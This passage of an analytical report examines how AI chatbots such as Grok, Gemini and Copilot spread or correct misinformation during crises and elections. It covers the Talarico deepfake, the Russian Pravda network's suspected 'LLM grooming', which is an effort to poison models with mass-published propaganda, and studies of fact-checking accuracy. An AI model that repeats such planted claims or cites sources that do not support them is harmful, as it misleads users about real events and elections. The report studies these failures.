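NPR also checked what people would have found through an ordinary search, a comparison that most audits lack. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by that lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots to challenge false stories. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's did much worse than Google's. A chatbot that makes mistakes may therefore still be better than what its user would otherwise have read.

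### Grok's mistakes in live crises

Grok's mistakes are the best documented because it replies publicly on X. In May 2025, it misidentified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the Bondi Beach attack, it accepted a fake image as authentic, according to The Independent. It made the opposite mistake during the Iran war, when it called genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu deepfakes.

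The Sudanese footage shows how a chatbot can strengthen a rumour made without AI. Anyone who doubted the caption could have asked Grok and received what looked like independent confirmation. The Netanyahu error instead gave people a reason to reject good evidence. Neither case shows what users did with the answer. Stockwell worries that the airbase error could have increased the risk of military escalation, but he does not report that any official acted on it.

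### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The man claimed to be Zyon Lewis, a former student of Talarico's. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the video as probably AI-generated. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The video had more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account that posted it.

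The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. That same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real Zyon Lewis had said he was not the man in the video.

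Someone had accused Talarico, so answering the question with a plain "yes" would have been literally true but badly misleading. A good answer would have explained where the accusation came from and that nothing supported it. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections a month earlier.

Brandt argues that AI now spreads propaganda as well as helping to make it, and that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a post. The second point is plausible, but the first needs more evidence, because someone who asks a chatbot about an accusation has probably already heard of it. Chatbots may have mattered more by confirming the story to people who doubted it. Nobody has published how many people asked, or whether any of them changed their vote. Brandt also thinks it unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or merely benefited from them.

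### The dispute over the Pravda network

That uncertainty is central to a longer dispute about Pravda, a network of websites that republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network had about 150 sites in March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and Decode39 later put the number at nearly 300. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers remove Pravda from its training data. It puts Pravda's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles, or almost 10,000 a day.

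The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots instead of human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming, after the large language models behind chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, repeats the argument in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (2026) that the network publishes large amounts of material so that models will absorb its claims.

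In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, asking each one four times from accounts in Manchester and four times from accounts in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a site in the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, but about a third of the other answers that cited the network treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

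All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Three broad questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, their term for gaps in the information available in search results. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones and counting some answers that flagged the claim as false.

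Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions 32 times, which shows how consistent the answers are, but they asked only 13 questions, all in English. They expected successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of subjects, but a propagandist might succeed only on subjects nobody else has written about. A citation also shows only that a web search found the page. To detect claims absorbed in training, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search turned off.

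Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, notes that the findings on grooming and data voids are compatible. NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The network may be meant for chatbots and still work mainly when reliable sources are missing. The evidence for data voids is stronger than the evidence for successful grooming, because it rests on what chatbots cited and when. The evidence that the network was meant for chatbots comes mostly from its huge output and small readership.

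An unexpected attack creates the conditions in which Alyukov and colleagues found citations to the network's sites. The network publishes almost 10,000 articles a day, so it is likely to publish something about the attack before most newsrooms have confirmed anything. Blocking its sites would help only partly. *SWARM* (2026) examined 2,183 search results on 20 pro-Kremlin narratives and found that a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages supporting those narratives, including some from mainstream outlets.

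### Who asks, and whether the answers change belief

The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). This figure excludes people who read an AI summary while searching for something else, and it does not measure use during a crisis.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests on X between February and September 2025 for Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a post. However, Grok's replies often reach only small audiences, according to research cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

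People who read chatbots' answers may be influenced by them. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an earlier study led by Matthew DeVerna (2023), tested 2,159 people on 40 political headlines, PsyPost reports. The AI correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the AI was unsure about them.

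Few users seem likely to catch such errors by checking the evidence. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to sources. Wack and Warren found that just 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Corrections and warnings

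Chatbots also correct falsehoods at a scale that human fact-checkers cannot match. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post that displayed a Community Note. Of the posts it rated true or false, it rated 51% true. Community Notes cannot display a note confirming that a post is accurate, so Grok gives users reassurance about genuine material that they cannot get from the notes.

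Wack and Warren cite Renault's research, in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time in a sample of 188 posts. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59% of the time, so much of the disagreement may reflect posts that are hard to judge.

Grok can do well in a crisis when fact-checkers have already checked the claims. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, and some posts claimed that genuine footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to the school, and Grok then cited its findings repeatedly, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Grok's mentions of Factnameh rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on the first day, and reached 560 in 17 languages by the ceasefire. These figures show that a small newsroom's work can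 quickly reach people who would never visit its website, but not how often Grok was right overall, because ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh. Yet 14.6% of fact-checking organisations block the software that AI services use to collect pages, according to a survey that ASL19 cites.

Full Fact saw similar corrections. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real changed its answer after Full Fact published its article. Grok also corrected a false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

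The CETaS researchers want chatbots to display a pop-up warning that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding and no fact-check exists yet. Alyukov and colleagues suggest a narrower warning, triggered when a search finds few credible sources. This seems better, because general warnings about deepfakes also reduced trust in genuine videos. But the chatbot would need to recognise that credible sources were lacking even when dozens of sites had copied the same rumour.

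The wording and position of a warning also matter. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. DeVerna's results suggest that even a prominent "unconfirmed" could make a false claim more believable. A chatbot asked for an attacker's name could instead first say that the police have not released one, and leave out the rumoured name.
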